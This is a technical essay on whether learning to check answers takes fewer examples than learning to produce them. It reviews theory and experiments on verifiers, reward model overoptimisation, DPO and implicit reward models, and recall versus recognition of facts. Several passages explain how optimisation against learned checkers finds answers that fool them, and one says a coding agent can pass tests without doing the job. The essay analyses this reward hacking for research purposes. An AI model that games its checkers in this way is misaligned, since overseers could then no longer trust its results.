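Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of examples and δ is 0.01, the model generates errors at least 39% of the time. When facts have no pattern, as with birthdays, no learner can classify the ones it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues also recover the earlier result that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

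The bound is informative only for models that match the training distribution reasonably well. A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes an error. Its classifier accepts that one answer and rejects almost everything else, so err_iiv is close to 1/2, but δ is close to 1, so the bound is close to zero. The bound is also close to zero for the generator that outputs the largest number plus one, because it puts all its probability on a single answer. Kalai and colleagues count such models as failures because pretraining aims to reproduce the full variety of its data. They also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce errors or fail to produce some valid outputs.

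The learner in Kalai and colleagues' classification problem also has labelled errors, while Gold's learner sees only valid examples. The integer checker can be impossible to identify exactly from valid examples alone. With labels, it is easy to learn approximately, by the PAC standard, because its class has VC dimension 1.

The bound also doesn't account for computation. Suppose the valid strings are lists of 20 squares modulo N, and the errors are lists that contain at least one hard-to-recognise non-square. A generator can square 20 random numbers and never make a mistake. The classifier derived from its probabilities is also perfect, as the bound implies, but running it means deciding whether all 20 numbers are squares. So low generation error shows that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can run it.

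For a base language model, running the classifier usually takes little compute, because the model calculates a probability for each word as it writes. But when a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, the probability of the answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and there may be no efficient way to calculate that sum.

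## Does a learned checker stay right on answers chosen to pass it?

The hand-written tour checker is right even about lists designed to fool it, whereas a PAC guarantee only limits a learned checker's average error on answers drawn from some distribution D. People and training algorithms act on the answers that the checker accepts, which can be very unrepresentative of D.

Suppose a generator is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. In a million attempts, the checker accepts all 1,000 right answers and 9,990 of the 999,000 wrong ones. That is about ten wrong answers for each right one, even though 99% of the checker's verdicts are correct. A useless checker that rejected everything would have a lower error rate, 0.1%.

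For 99% of the accepted answers to be right, the checker could accept only about one in every 100,000 wrong answers. The finite-class bound grows in proportion to 1/ε, so reaching that error rate takes about 1,000 times as many labelled examples as reaching 1%. For a class whose members take 1,000 bits to specify, that is 70 million examples instead of 70,000.

The ratio stays at ten to one however many answers the generator samples. Suppose training then teaches the generator to reproduce the accepted answers in the same proportions. It is now right 9% of the time, up from 0.1%. But every answer it gives passes, so the checker is wrong about 91% of them, even though its error on D is still 1%. More training on the same checker's verdicts would not help, because every answer gets the same verdict.

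If a system only picks the best-scoring of n independent answers from D, the chance that the checker misjudges the chosen answer is at most nε, because the chance that it misjudges at least one of the n is at most nε. With an error of 1%, this bound reaches 100% at 100 samples, so it guarantees nothing for 100 or more. Reinforcement learning has no such bound, because it can make the generator produce answers that almost never occur in D.

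### Guarantees that hold for every solution

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how many examples it takes to learn checkers with stronger guarantees. Their checkers read a problem and a step-by-step solution. The checker decides whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and a solution passes if the checker accepts every step.

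Their weakest goal is simple verification. The learner receives solutions from a fixed distribution, each labeled as correct or with the position of its first faulty step. The finite-class bound applies unchanged, so the number of examples needed grows with log |H|. For infinite classes, it grows with the VC dimension times the logarithm of the maximum number of steps, so long solutions need only slightly more data than short ones.

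This guarantee fails once the generator uses the checker's feedback. If the checker rejects step 7, the generator can keep replacing that step until a solution passes. If the checker has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, it will accept at least one of 70 independent wrong attempts about half the time. The revised solutions also no longer come from D, so even the 1% error rate is no longer guaranteed.

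Balcan and colleagues call their stronger goal trustable verification. On most problems, the checker must accept no wrong solution, wherever the solution came from. For each training problem, the learner receives all the correct solutions from a "gold standard reasoner", and there can be only a few per problem. At each point in a gold solution, the learner then creates negative examples by labelling as faulty every possible step that no gold solution takes there. This works only if the set of possible steps is finite. With three gold solutions of 20 steps each and 50 possible steps, one problem yields at most 3,000 labelled steps.

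The bound has the same form as before, but it now applies to the number of training problems. For a class of 2^20 checkers, about 370 problems are enough for the checker to be fully correct on 95% of new problems, with 99% probability. A few hundred problems can rule out every wrong solution because each wrong solution has a first step where it departs from the gold solutions, and the training data include a label for every such step. A checker that accepts even one wrong solution to a training problem therefore contradicts at least one label.

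On the other 5% of problems, the checker may accept anything. More attempts at a given problem do not weaken the guarantee, but a generator that could choose its own problems might find ones in that 5%. The checker also rejects correct solutions that the gold standard reasoner would not give.

### When a checker is also a generator

If each problem has only one gold solution, anyone with a trustable checker that judges every step can use it to generate that solution. They submit each possible first step until the checker accepts one, then do the same for each later step. With 20 steps and 50 options for each, this takes at most 1,000 calls, although there are about 10^34 possible solutions. Conversely, anyone with a generator that produces the gold solution can check a proposed solution by comparing the two.

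Balcan and colleagues conclude that learning such a checker is equivalent to learning a generator, as long as there are few possible steps. This is because the checker rejects even valid steps if they do not lead to the gold solution, so its verdicts show which steps to take.

The gap returns if the checker judges only complete solutions. The researchers' example is Unique-SAT, in which the task is to find the only combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. Suppose each step sets the next variable. A checker can quickly test a complete set of values by substituting them into the formula, but finding those values is hard. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1985 that no efficient randomised algorithm can do it for all such formulas, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

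With 100 variables, a checker that judged each step would make it possible to find a solution in at most 200 calls. Under the same assumption, no such checker can be fast on every formula. The checker for complete solutions works only once all 100 variables have values, and there are 2^100 combinations to try. But a programmer can write this checker without any data, so the example shows a gap in running time, not in the number of training examples.

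### One correct solution per problem

For most tasks, nobody can list every acceptable solution, so Balcan and colleagues also consider a learner that sees one random correct solution per problem and no wrong ones, much like the learner in Gold's language identification. Balcan and colleagues' learner must never accept a wrong solution, and on most problems it must accept most of the correct ones.

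Their method keeps every checker in the class that accepts all the examples, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining checkers do. If the class contains the right checker, that checker always remains, so the method never accepts a wrong solution. But it may reject many correct ones until it has eliminated the overly strict checkers. To accept a share of at least 1 − η of the correct solutions on all but a share ε of the problems, it is enough to have

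m ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

examples. This grows with |H| itself and not with its logarithm. For 2^20 checkers, with η = 10%, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, it comes to about 145 million examples. For a network with 1.4 billion 32-bit weights, the number has more than 13 billion digits.

A lower bound shows that no method can avoid this growth for every class. In one example, all possible solutions to a single problem fall into 1,000 equal groups. One group is wrong, and the learner does not know which. The class has 1,000 checkers, each of which rejects a different group and accepts the rest. A correct example rules out only the checker that rejects its group. After 250 examples, at least 750 groups remain unseen. A checker that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept some from at least a third of the unseen groups. The wrong group could be any of the unseen ones, so the checker has at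 least a one in three chance of accepting a wrong solution.

The same task is trivial by the PAC standard. If solutions came evenly from all 1,000 groups, a checker that accepted everything would be wrong only 0.1% of the time, without any training. But a generator that found the one group of wrong solutions could get a wrong solution past this checker every time.

Some classes are much easier to learn. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference, an unknown subset is valid, and a solution is correct if it uses only valid rules. This class also has 2^20 checkers, but the learner can list the rules that appear in correct solutions and accept only those. The bound then depends on log |H|, which gives about 3,700 examples, ignoring constants. This works for any class closed under intersection, meaning that for any two checkers in the class, some checker in the class accepts exactly the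 solutions they both accept.

Correct examples can teach a list of permitted moves, but they are a very inefficient way to find one hidden exception to a permissive rule. Checking code for a deliberately concealed flaw seems closer to finding such an exception. The soundness guarantee also requires the class of candidate checkers to contain a perfect one, which no one can confirm for a neural network that judges summaries or research plans.

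### Allowing a few mistakes

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gets around the lower bound by letting the checker make some mistakes. It counts soundness mistakes, which let a faulty step through, separately from completeness mistakes, which reject a correct one. In its online model, solutions arrive one at a time, and the learner either accepts each one or names its first faulty step. An expert then gives the correct verdict. The solutions need not follow any distribution, and they may depend on the learner's earlier verdicts.

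If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can follow a majority vote of the checkers that are still consistent with the expert's answers. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so with a class of 2^20 checkers the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake has to reject a step whenever any remaining checker rejects it. For some classes of this size, that learner makes 1,048,575 mistakes.

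Allowing even one soundness mistake greatly reduces the worst-case total of mistakes. For 2^20 checkers, the total falls to at most 1,447 with one soundness mistake allowed and to at most 184 with two. In the example with one wrong group, it falls from 999 to one, because the learner can accept everything until it accepts a wrong solution and then reject that solution's group from then on.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the penalty is γ_s for a soundness mistake (a false acceptance) and γ_c for a completeness mistake (a false rejection), the lowest total penalty that a learner can guarantee in this example is the smaller of γ_s and 999γ_c. Accepting everything is therefore better unless one false acceptance is worse than 999 false rejections. Accepting a faulty change to a nuclear plant's software might be that bad, but accepting a misleading summary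 probably isn't.

For other classes, allowing a few soundness mistakes doesn't help. In one of the paper's geometric examples, a step is valid if it lies in the space spanned by the problem's vectors and one hidden vector. In ten dimensions, a learner allowed at most eight soundness mistakes can make an unlimited number of completeness mistakes. With nine allowed, it makes at most nine mistakes in total.

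### Learning from a perfect checker's transcripts

Balcan and colleagues use these checkers to improve weak generators. Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of producing a correct next step whenever all earlier steps are correct. Without a checker, its chance of completing a 20-step solution is 10^−20. With a perfect checker, it can retry each step until one passes. Allowing up to 76 attempts per step, or 1,520 in all, gives it a 99% chance of finishing. To count as correct, a step must also leave the generator able to reach a full solution, so the checker has to test for this as well as for valid logic.

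A learned checker can replace the perfect one. The combined system then either gives a solution or answers "I don't know". The probability of a wrong solution depends on how often the checker accepts a wrong step (a soundness mistake). Rejecting a correct step (a completeness mistake) mainly leads to more "I don't know" answers. The learner needs an expert to label the steps that the generator proposes in response to the learner's verdicts, including its mistaken verdicts.

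The paper proves that it can be much less efficient to train on recorded transcripts of a generator working with a perfect checker, such as a careful human expert, although this would be simpler. In the paper's construction, the generator proposes steps from two sets. The small set, which it rarely uses, has n steps, and a fixed share of them are wrong. The large set has at least eight times as many steps as there are transcripts, and only one step is wrong. The generator normally picks at random, but once the checker has rejected a correct step, the generator proposes the large set's wrong step half the time.

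A perfect checker never rejects a correct step, so it never triggers this behaviour. Its transcripts are therefore unlikely to contain the hidden wrong step, and they leave most of the small set unlabelled. As a result, a checker trained on these transcripts will sometimes accept a wrong step from the small set, or reject a correct one and then face the hidden step. It can guard against the hidden step only by rejecting much of the large set, even though nearly all the steps in that set are correct.

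A checker trained on m transcripts must either reject correct steps at a rate that does not shrink as m grows, or accept a wrong step with probability of order n/m. A learner that trains on its own interactions can reduce the probability of accepting a wrong step to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, while rejecting correct steps at a rate of about n/m.

This generator is artificial because its behaviour depends on whether a rejection was mistaken. But a language model might well try something unusual after a checker rejects its best idea, and a perfect checker's records would not include that attempt. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a stored list of them can supply the labels instead of an expert, but the learner still has to train on its own interactions.

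### Optimising against reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how learned checkers fail when answers are chosen to pass them. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a generator against a small model's scores and measured the results with the gold model.

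The small model's scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. When the system picks the best of n answers, the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the generator's original distribution. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The numbers α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

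By this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if the peak came at 19 samples, selection would lose all its benefit by about 8,000 samples. The formula for reinforcement learning is similar, but has log d in place of d inside the brackets.

Simple random noise would not produce such a fall. If a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would still rise by half a point on average for each extra point of the reward model's score. The decline means either that the noise took a different form or that the reward models made systematic errors and selection favoured answers that benefited from them.

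More data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and above that number they improved steadily. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. If so, average error helps to predict how well a reward model will withstand optimisation, but not the point at which the gold score will start to fall.

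The larger generator did not exploit the reward model more. Gold-standard scores peaked at almost the same divergence for generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The comparison covered only these two sizes, and the gold standard was itself a reward model from the same family, so the result may not hold for human judgement or for today's generators.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* repeated the comparison with an exact checker in 2026. The task was to find a four-instruction program that turns given inputs into given outputs. The exact checker ran each program, while the learned checker, trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task, judged it by counts of instructions and pairs of instructions. Programs chosen at random matched 8% of the test cases. When the exact checker chose from 2,048 programs, the figure rose to 83%. When the learned checker chose, the figure peaked at around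 512 programs and fell to 10% at 2,048.

This learned checker was deliberately crude. In a larger set of about 10^10 possible programs, the quality of its choices levelled off instead of getting worse, so the fall is not inevitable, at least within the range tested. The paper also used language models to judge solutions to two standard sets of programming problems. A weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one stayed significantly more reliable. Prompting an adversarial model to write solutions that the judge would score highly did not raise the scores. But picking the highest-scoring of many honest attempts was enough to produce answers that the judge overrated.

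The same paper reports a reinforcement learning experiment in which a fixed reward model's scores climbed while the reward from running the programs fell by 90%. Repeatedly retraining the reward model on results from running a tenth of the programs made the final reward six times as high as with the fixed model. In the paper's program-search tests, labels on the answers the checker currently favoured were about ten times as useful as labels on random answers. These results fit the theory in *Verify to Amplify*, although the experiments are small and the paper describes them as demonstrations of mechanisms.

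Nobody has settled how far one can safely optimise against a given reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the curve that Gao and colleagues found and studies how the permitted divergence should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, argues that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as generators improve, and this includes automatic tests. A test suite shows exactly whether a program passes, but passing is only a proxy for what the user wanted, so a capable agent can pass the tests without doing the job.

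The paper concludes that developers must keep improving the checker along with the generator. If that is right, each stronger generator requires new labels for training the checker, and a fair comparison between learning to check and learning to generate would have to count those labels among the examples needed to learn to check.

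## What have experiments found when models learn to check and to produce?

A fair comparison between learning to check and learning to produce would start both learners from the same network and train them on the same examples. Swamy and colleagues came close to this in their experiments on summarising forum posts. They compared training a generator directly on people's preferences with a two-stage method, which first trains a reward model on those preferences and then uses it to train the generator. Their theorem predicts that both methods give the same result under ideal conditions, but the two-stage method produced clearly better summaries.

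### The same comparisons used in two ways

The experiments used the three Pythia models from the researchers' comparison of reward model sizes. The researchers first trained each model to imitate existing summaries of about 117,000 posts, then trained it on about 93,000 comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a generator to make the preferred summary in each pair more probable relative to the other. They call this the offline method because the generator learns from a fixed set of summaries.

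For the online method, the researchers trained a copy of the starting model as a reward model on the same comparisons. The generator then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. They applied DPO to these new pairs with the same settings and number of training steps as before. Both methods therefore used the same human judgements and optimiser, and differed only in the pairs that DPO received.

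With GPT-4o as the judge, the online generators' win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline generators'. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained both on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons.

The experiment measures how good a generator becomes with a given number of human comparisons, so it is relevant to how many examples are needed. It does not show how many fewer comparisons are needed with the reward model. That would require testing, for example, whether the online method with a quarter of the comparisons does as well as the offline method with all of them. The two methods also used different amounts of computation, since the online method required training a second network and generating and scoring about 2.3 million summaries.

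Swamy and colleagues see the gap as evidence for their hypothesis that a reward model is easier to learn from these comparisons than a good generator. The hypothesis also implies that unlimited comparisons should close the gap, because they would determine what the generator should do in every situation. Since the gap did not shrink, they conclude that closing it for summarisation would take far more comparisons than they had. That may be right, but a shrinking gap would also have fitted the hypothesis, so this result is only a weak test of it.

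They also considered other explanations. GPT-4o might have liked the style of the online generators, but an extra round of online training also improved the training objective, which they calculated without GPT-4o. The online method might have benefited from more training pairs, but nearly tripling its pairs by adding posts hardly raised the win rate.

A third test is harder to reconcile with their hypothesis. The researchers replaced the original comparisons, which involved summaries from many different systems, with pairs that the starting model had written itself and GPT-4o had labelled. Online training from the starting model then did only about as well as offline training. They did not find this surprising, since the reward model was now just relabelling the same kind of summaries, and they stress that a further online round still improved the offline generator. But the same comparison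 had shown the gap of 10 to 12 points with the original data, and good summaries had not become any easier to write. Part of that gap may therefore come from letting a generator learn from its own summaries instead of other systems', an explanation earlier researchers had proposed. The reward model adds no human information, as Swamy and colleagues object, but training may still make better use of the same information when it comes as the generator's own attempts.

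### Tasks where a reward model should not help

If the online method works because checking is simpler than producing, it should lose its advantage on tasks where producing is just as simple. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. If an answer is a single token, the generator has no later tokens to account for, and the best policy follows directly from the scores. Two-word summaries come close to this case. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results. An extra round of online training raised the offline generator's win rate by only about one point.

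In the second task, the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in the same order in the model's summary. The simplest exact checker would have to store the reference summary of every post, and anyone with that checker could get a perfect score by copying the stored summary. The extra online round did not improve the score in this task. A second offline pass improved it slightly, so the generator had not already reached the highest possible score.

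In these two tasks, online training started from a generator that offline training had already improved, so the right comparison is with the same extra round on ordinary summaries, which did help. In the earlier comparison, online training started from a model that had not yet been trained on any preferences, so these results do not mean that the gap fell from 10 or 12 points to one.

Both tasks may also have made the reward model less useful for other reasons. The generator varied its wording very little across the 25 candidates, and each had at most five tokens, so many may have been identical, which would have left the reward model little to rank. For ROUGE-L, a reward model cannot determine the reference summary of a post outside its training data, so what it learned about the training posts may not have carried over to the test posts. A better test would make producing easier without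 changing the length of the answers, the variety of the candidates or the accuracy of the reward model.

### Does a generator have to produce right answers to recognise them?

Swamy and colleagues also trained generators to serve as reward models, scoring each answer by its log probability. They trained these and their ordinary reward models on the same comparisons. The ordinary models ranked new pairs more accurately and chose better summaries from a pool of candidates. The researchers argue that this is because a model that scores answers by their probability has to learn to generate, which is harder than learning to check.

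*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* disputes this explanation. It calls the ordinary kind explicit and the kind based on probabilities implicit. An implicit reward model π gives an answer y to a problem x the score

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π_ref is the model before training and β is a fixed positive number. An answer thus scores well if training has made it more probable, even if it is still very improbable.

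Suppose the starting model answers correctly once in a million attempts. Training then doubles the probability of every correct answer and reduces the probability of every wrong answer by about one part in a million. Every correct answer now scores β ln 2, or about 0.69β, and every wrong answer scores slightly below zero, so the model never ranks a wrong answer above a right one when used as a checker. But when it generates answers, it is still right only twice in a million attempts. For it to be right half the time, training would have to raise the odds of a correct answer about a millionfold.

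The paper's theorem generalises this example. An implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if training has multiplied the total probability of correct answers by no more than e^(δ/β), however rare correct answers were to begin with. So a model can check perfectly without having learned to generate correct answers. The theorem shows only that such a model exists. It does not establish how many examples training would need to find it, or how large a network it would take.

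### Tours of ten cities

The researchers then tested whether training finds such a model, using Hamiltonian cycles on maps of ten cities. They started each map with the ten roads of a random tour, then added each of the other 35 possible roads with 20% probability. They trained explicit and implicit reward models, both based on a billion-parameter version of Pythia, on 1,000 examples. Each example had a map, a valid tour and an invalid list of the same ten cities.

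On 200 new maps, the explicit model ranked the valid tour above the invalid list 98.0% of the time, and the implicit model did so 99.3% of the time. The implicit model also generated one tour for each of the 1,200 maps in each of three training runs. None of the 3,600 tours was valid, so its true success rate is probably below 0.1%.

This implicit model ranked the pairs slightly more accurately than the explicit model. It should have done worse if learning to generate were what makes implicit models less accurate.

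But the high accuracy doesn't prove that either model learned to check a whole tour. The paper's appendix describes the invalid lists as orderings of the cities that do not form a Hamiltonian cycle, but doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. If the lists were random, most would have been easy to reject. An average map has 17 of the 45 possible roads, so a random list would need about six roads that don't exist. A checker that looked up only three of the ten legs in each list, and guessed if it found no missing road, would rank about 97% of the pairs correctly. With four legs, it would get about 99% right, which is close to what the trained models achieved.

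Lists with only one missing road would be a harder test. The checker that looks up four legs would find the missing road 40% of the time and guess the rest of the time, so it would rank only 70% of such pairs correctly. Until someone runs that test, we can conclude that a model can learn to tell most invalid lists from valid tours without learning to produce tours, but not that it learned the complete rule.

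The researchers chose this task because it has a gap between generation and verification unless P = NP. But P ≠ NP has no consequences for maps of a fixed size. With ten cities there are only 181,440 possible tours, and a laptop can try them all in well under a second. The experiment measures accuracy after training on a fixed number of examples, not how many examples a generator would need if developers trained it specifically to find tours.

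### Sensitivity to wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues that implicit reward models are less accurate because they depend too much on the exact words of an answer, not because of generation.

A generator's probabilities for the next word must add up to one, so if training makes "sure" more probable, alternatives such as "certainly" become less probable. An implicit reward model may therefore lower its score for an answer that means the same as the preferred one. An explicit reward model does not have this constraint. It calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations.

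The researchers proved an extreme version of this for a simplified case, in which the training answers are one token long and the internal representations stay fixed. In that case, an implicit model does no better than chance at ranking pairs of tokens that it never saw in training, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

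They demonstrated the effect with short replies to statements. The models learned to prefer replies that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is sure", to replies that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these replies perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers used different words with the same meanings, such as "absolutely" and "nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, far worse than chance.

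The researchers also trained both kinds on more realistic data, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of answer pairs that the trained models ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chat comparisons | New chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| 2,000 chat comparisons | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
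| 2,000 chat comparisons | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| 1,000 maths comparisons | New answers from the same maths data | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| 1,000 maths comparisons | Maths answers from another data set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| 1,000 maths comparisons | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, implicit models did better than explicit models on maths and code. Correct maths answers and working code are harder to produce than to recognise, at least for models of this size, so implicit models should have done especially badly there if that difficulty were the main problem. Implicit models did much worse when the kind of task stayed the same but the form of the answers changed. The researchers do not explain why implicit models sometimes transfer better to a new kind of task, but they expect factors other than wording to matter.

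These results challenge one part of Swamy and colleagues' argument, the claim that ordinary reward models rank answers more accurately because they don't have to learn to generate. They don't settle whether generators do better when trained with a reward model because checking is simpler than producing. The researchers who reported the results accept that this may be the reason, but suggest that sensitivity to wording could also explain the improvement, since offline DPO trains the generator as an implicit reward model.

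The two explanations seem to imply different results for very short answers. If the online advantage comes from not having to plan ahead, it should disappear when answers are one token long. It could remain if it comes from sensitivity to wording, because the proof about unseen tokens applies to one-token answers. The advantage nearly disappeared with two-word summaries, which slightly favours Swamy and colleagues' explanation, though that test has other problems.

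### Practising one task and testing the other

A language model can solve a problem or judge a proposed answer by writing out its reasoning, so researchers can train it on one task and see whether it improves at the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports such an experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model had two versions, each trained for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning on about 17,000 maths problems.

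One version practised solving and earned a reward for each correct final answer. The other practised checking. At each step it attempted some problems, judged a selection of its own answers, and earned a reward only for correct verdicts. The researchers made sure that half of these answers were right, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict. They also left out problems on which every attempt had failed.

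The table shows the results in per cent. For checking, the models judged solutions written by another language model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The solving figures are averages over six sets of maths problems.

| Parameters | Checking, before training | Checking, after practice at solving | Checking, after practice at checking | Solving, after practice at solving | Solving, after practice at checking |
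|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

The researchers conclude that learning to check improves solving, but not the reverse. Their results for the two smaller models support the second part of that conclusion: practice at solving left the smallest model's checking almost unchanged and made the middle one's worse. But it improved the largest model's checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from practice at checking. Lu and colleagues had also found that better solvers were more useful for checking answers from other model families. Practice at solving may therefore fail to improve checking only in small models, but the researchers did not test any models larger than these three.

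The checking scores also depend on what share of the test solutions were correct. If 70% were correct, a checker that accepted every solution would have beaten every score in the table.

The evidence for the second half of the conclusion is that models never rewarded for solving ended up, on average, about as good at it as models that practised only solving. The results differed between tests. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the largest model solved 11.7% of the problems after practice at checking and 18.1% after practice at solving. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, practice at checking gave the better result, 74.7% compared with 70.9%. Practice at checking also led to much shorter solutions, with the largest model using about 1,150 tokens per problem, compared with about 4,460 after practice at solving.

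Similar final scores do not show how much either kind of practice helped. For the smallest model, the paper gives scores from before training, based on a majority vote among 32 attempts. On MATH500, the vote was right on 52.2% of problems before training, 54.2% after practice at solving and 55.2% after practice at checking. With 500 problems, differences of two or three points could be partly due to chance. Accuracy on single attempts may have improved more.

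The researchers suggest that practice at checking teaches a model to notice when its own reasoning is going wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the first steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked the models to continue from there. The models that had practised checking reached the right answer considerably more often than the others.

Another, simpler explanation may be that practice at checking includes a lot of practice at solving. According to the paper's description of the training data, the checker receives the problem and the proposed answer, but not the reasoning that led to it. If the proposed answer is just a number, the obvious way to check it is to solve the problem again.

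Models that alternated between practice at solving and practice at checking solved 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% of the problems on average, from the smallest model to the largest. All three did better than with practice at solving alone, but the middle model did equally well with practice at checking alone.

This study measures accuracy after equal numbers of training steps. It doesn't show that checking takes fewer examples to learn, since both versions used the same problems and reference answers. Practice at checking also took extra computation, because at each step the model wrote 1,024 attempts, from which the researchers selected 128 for it to judge.

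### Learning invented facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught language models invented facts to study whether models can learn to recognise a fact from fewer examples than they need to recall it. They distinguish this factual gap from the computational one, which they trace to P versus NP, and from an aesthetic one, as when someone recognises great prose but cannot write it.

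Researchers invented 150 facts, for example that a fictional medicine called Hoibalbali cures a fictional disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences and trained eight open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on them. After each pass over the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one. The training data contained no questions, so the models had to learn recall and recognition from the same statements.

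All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. At first they could do neither. Then recognition improved while recall was still near zero, and recall caught up later. It generally caught up sooner in larger models, and one of the smallest, Phi-4 Mini, still had a gap when training ended. The training loss, which developers usually monitor, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

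The timing of the three stages differed between models, so no single number of exposures separates them. In each pass, the researchers showed a model every fact in ten different wordings, and they tested it only between passes. The results therefore show which ability came first, but not exactly how many sentences either one took.

Part of the gap may come from how the tests work. Suppose a model knows enough about a disease to narrow the cure down to five of 100 possible medicines, and considers those five equally likely. If asked to name the cure, it will be right 20% of the time. If asked to judge a medicine, it could accept any of the five and reject the rest. It would then always accept the right cure and would accept a random wrong one only 4% of the time, for an average accuracy of 98%. The model has the same knowledge for both tasks, but naming the cure requires more. If the wrong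 medicines in the test were all drawn from the other four candidates, the model would accept every one. Davidson and colleagues also point out that the choice of wrong answers matters, since "Banana" is easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

The experiment compares recall and recognition on equal data, but it measures how many times a model must see a particular fact, not sample complexity. Learning 149 of the invented facts does not help a model judge the 150th, but a reward model is useful only if it can judge answers it has never seen.

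### How the gap reopens

After the models had learned the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues trained them further on unrelated real ones. Recall of the invented facts collapsed quickly, while recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A gap between recall and recognition that had closed could therefore reopen even though the facts had not changed.

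To see whether the same stages appear in commercial models, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3. Both companies have since released newer models. The researchers could not tell how often a fact occurred in the training data, so they used the type of fact and its date as a rough guide. They asked about dates from 2002 to 2024, covering stock market closing prices, which are widely reported, and NBA scores and winning lottery numbers, which get less coverage.

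For older events, the models often could neither recall nor recognise the facts, or could only recognise them. For more recent events, they could usually do both, and this change came earlier for stock prices than for basketball scores. The models never reached this last stage for lottery numbers. The order of these stages matches the controlled experiment, although types of fact and periods differ in more than how much people have written about them.

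The NBA results from around 2013 show how large the difference can be. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for half of the games. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each version separately. If its two verdicts are independent, there is a 70% chance (0.80 × 0.88) that it accepts only the correct score and a 2% chance that it accepts only the incorrect one. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

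Giving the models more time to reason did not noticeably improve recall or overall recognition. The gap was wider in the smaller versions that companies derive from their large models. These versions remained better at accepting correct statements than at rejecting incorrect ones.

Recognition can also lag behind recall. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in all ten sentences about each invented fact and trained the models on the new versions. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the fact, but when asked to judge answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was now wrong, so the models weren't trained to reject it.

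The researchers found traces of the same problem in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain position in a certain week on the Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart that changes weekly. The models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position one week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect faded as the gap grew to five weeks. When facts change, new statements may be enough to keep a generator up to date, while a checker may also need examples that reject the old answers.

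## Where do alignment arguments pass from one claim to the other?

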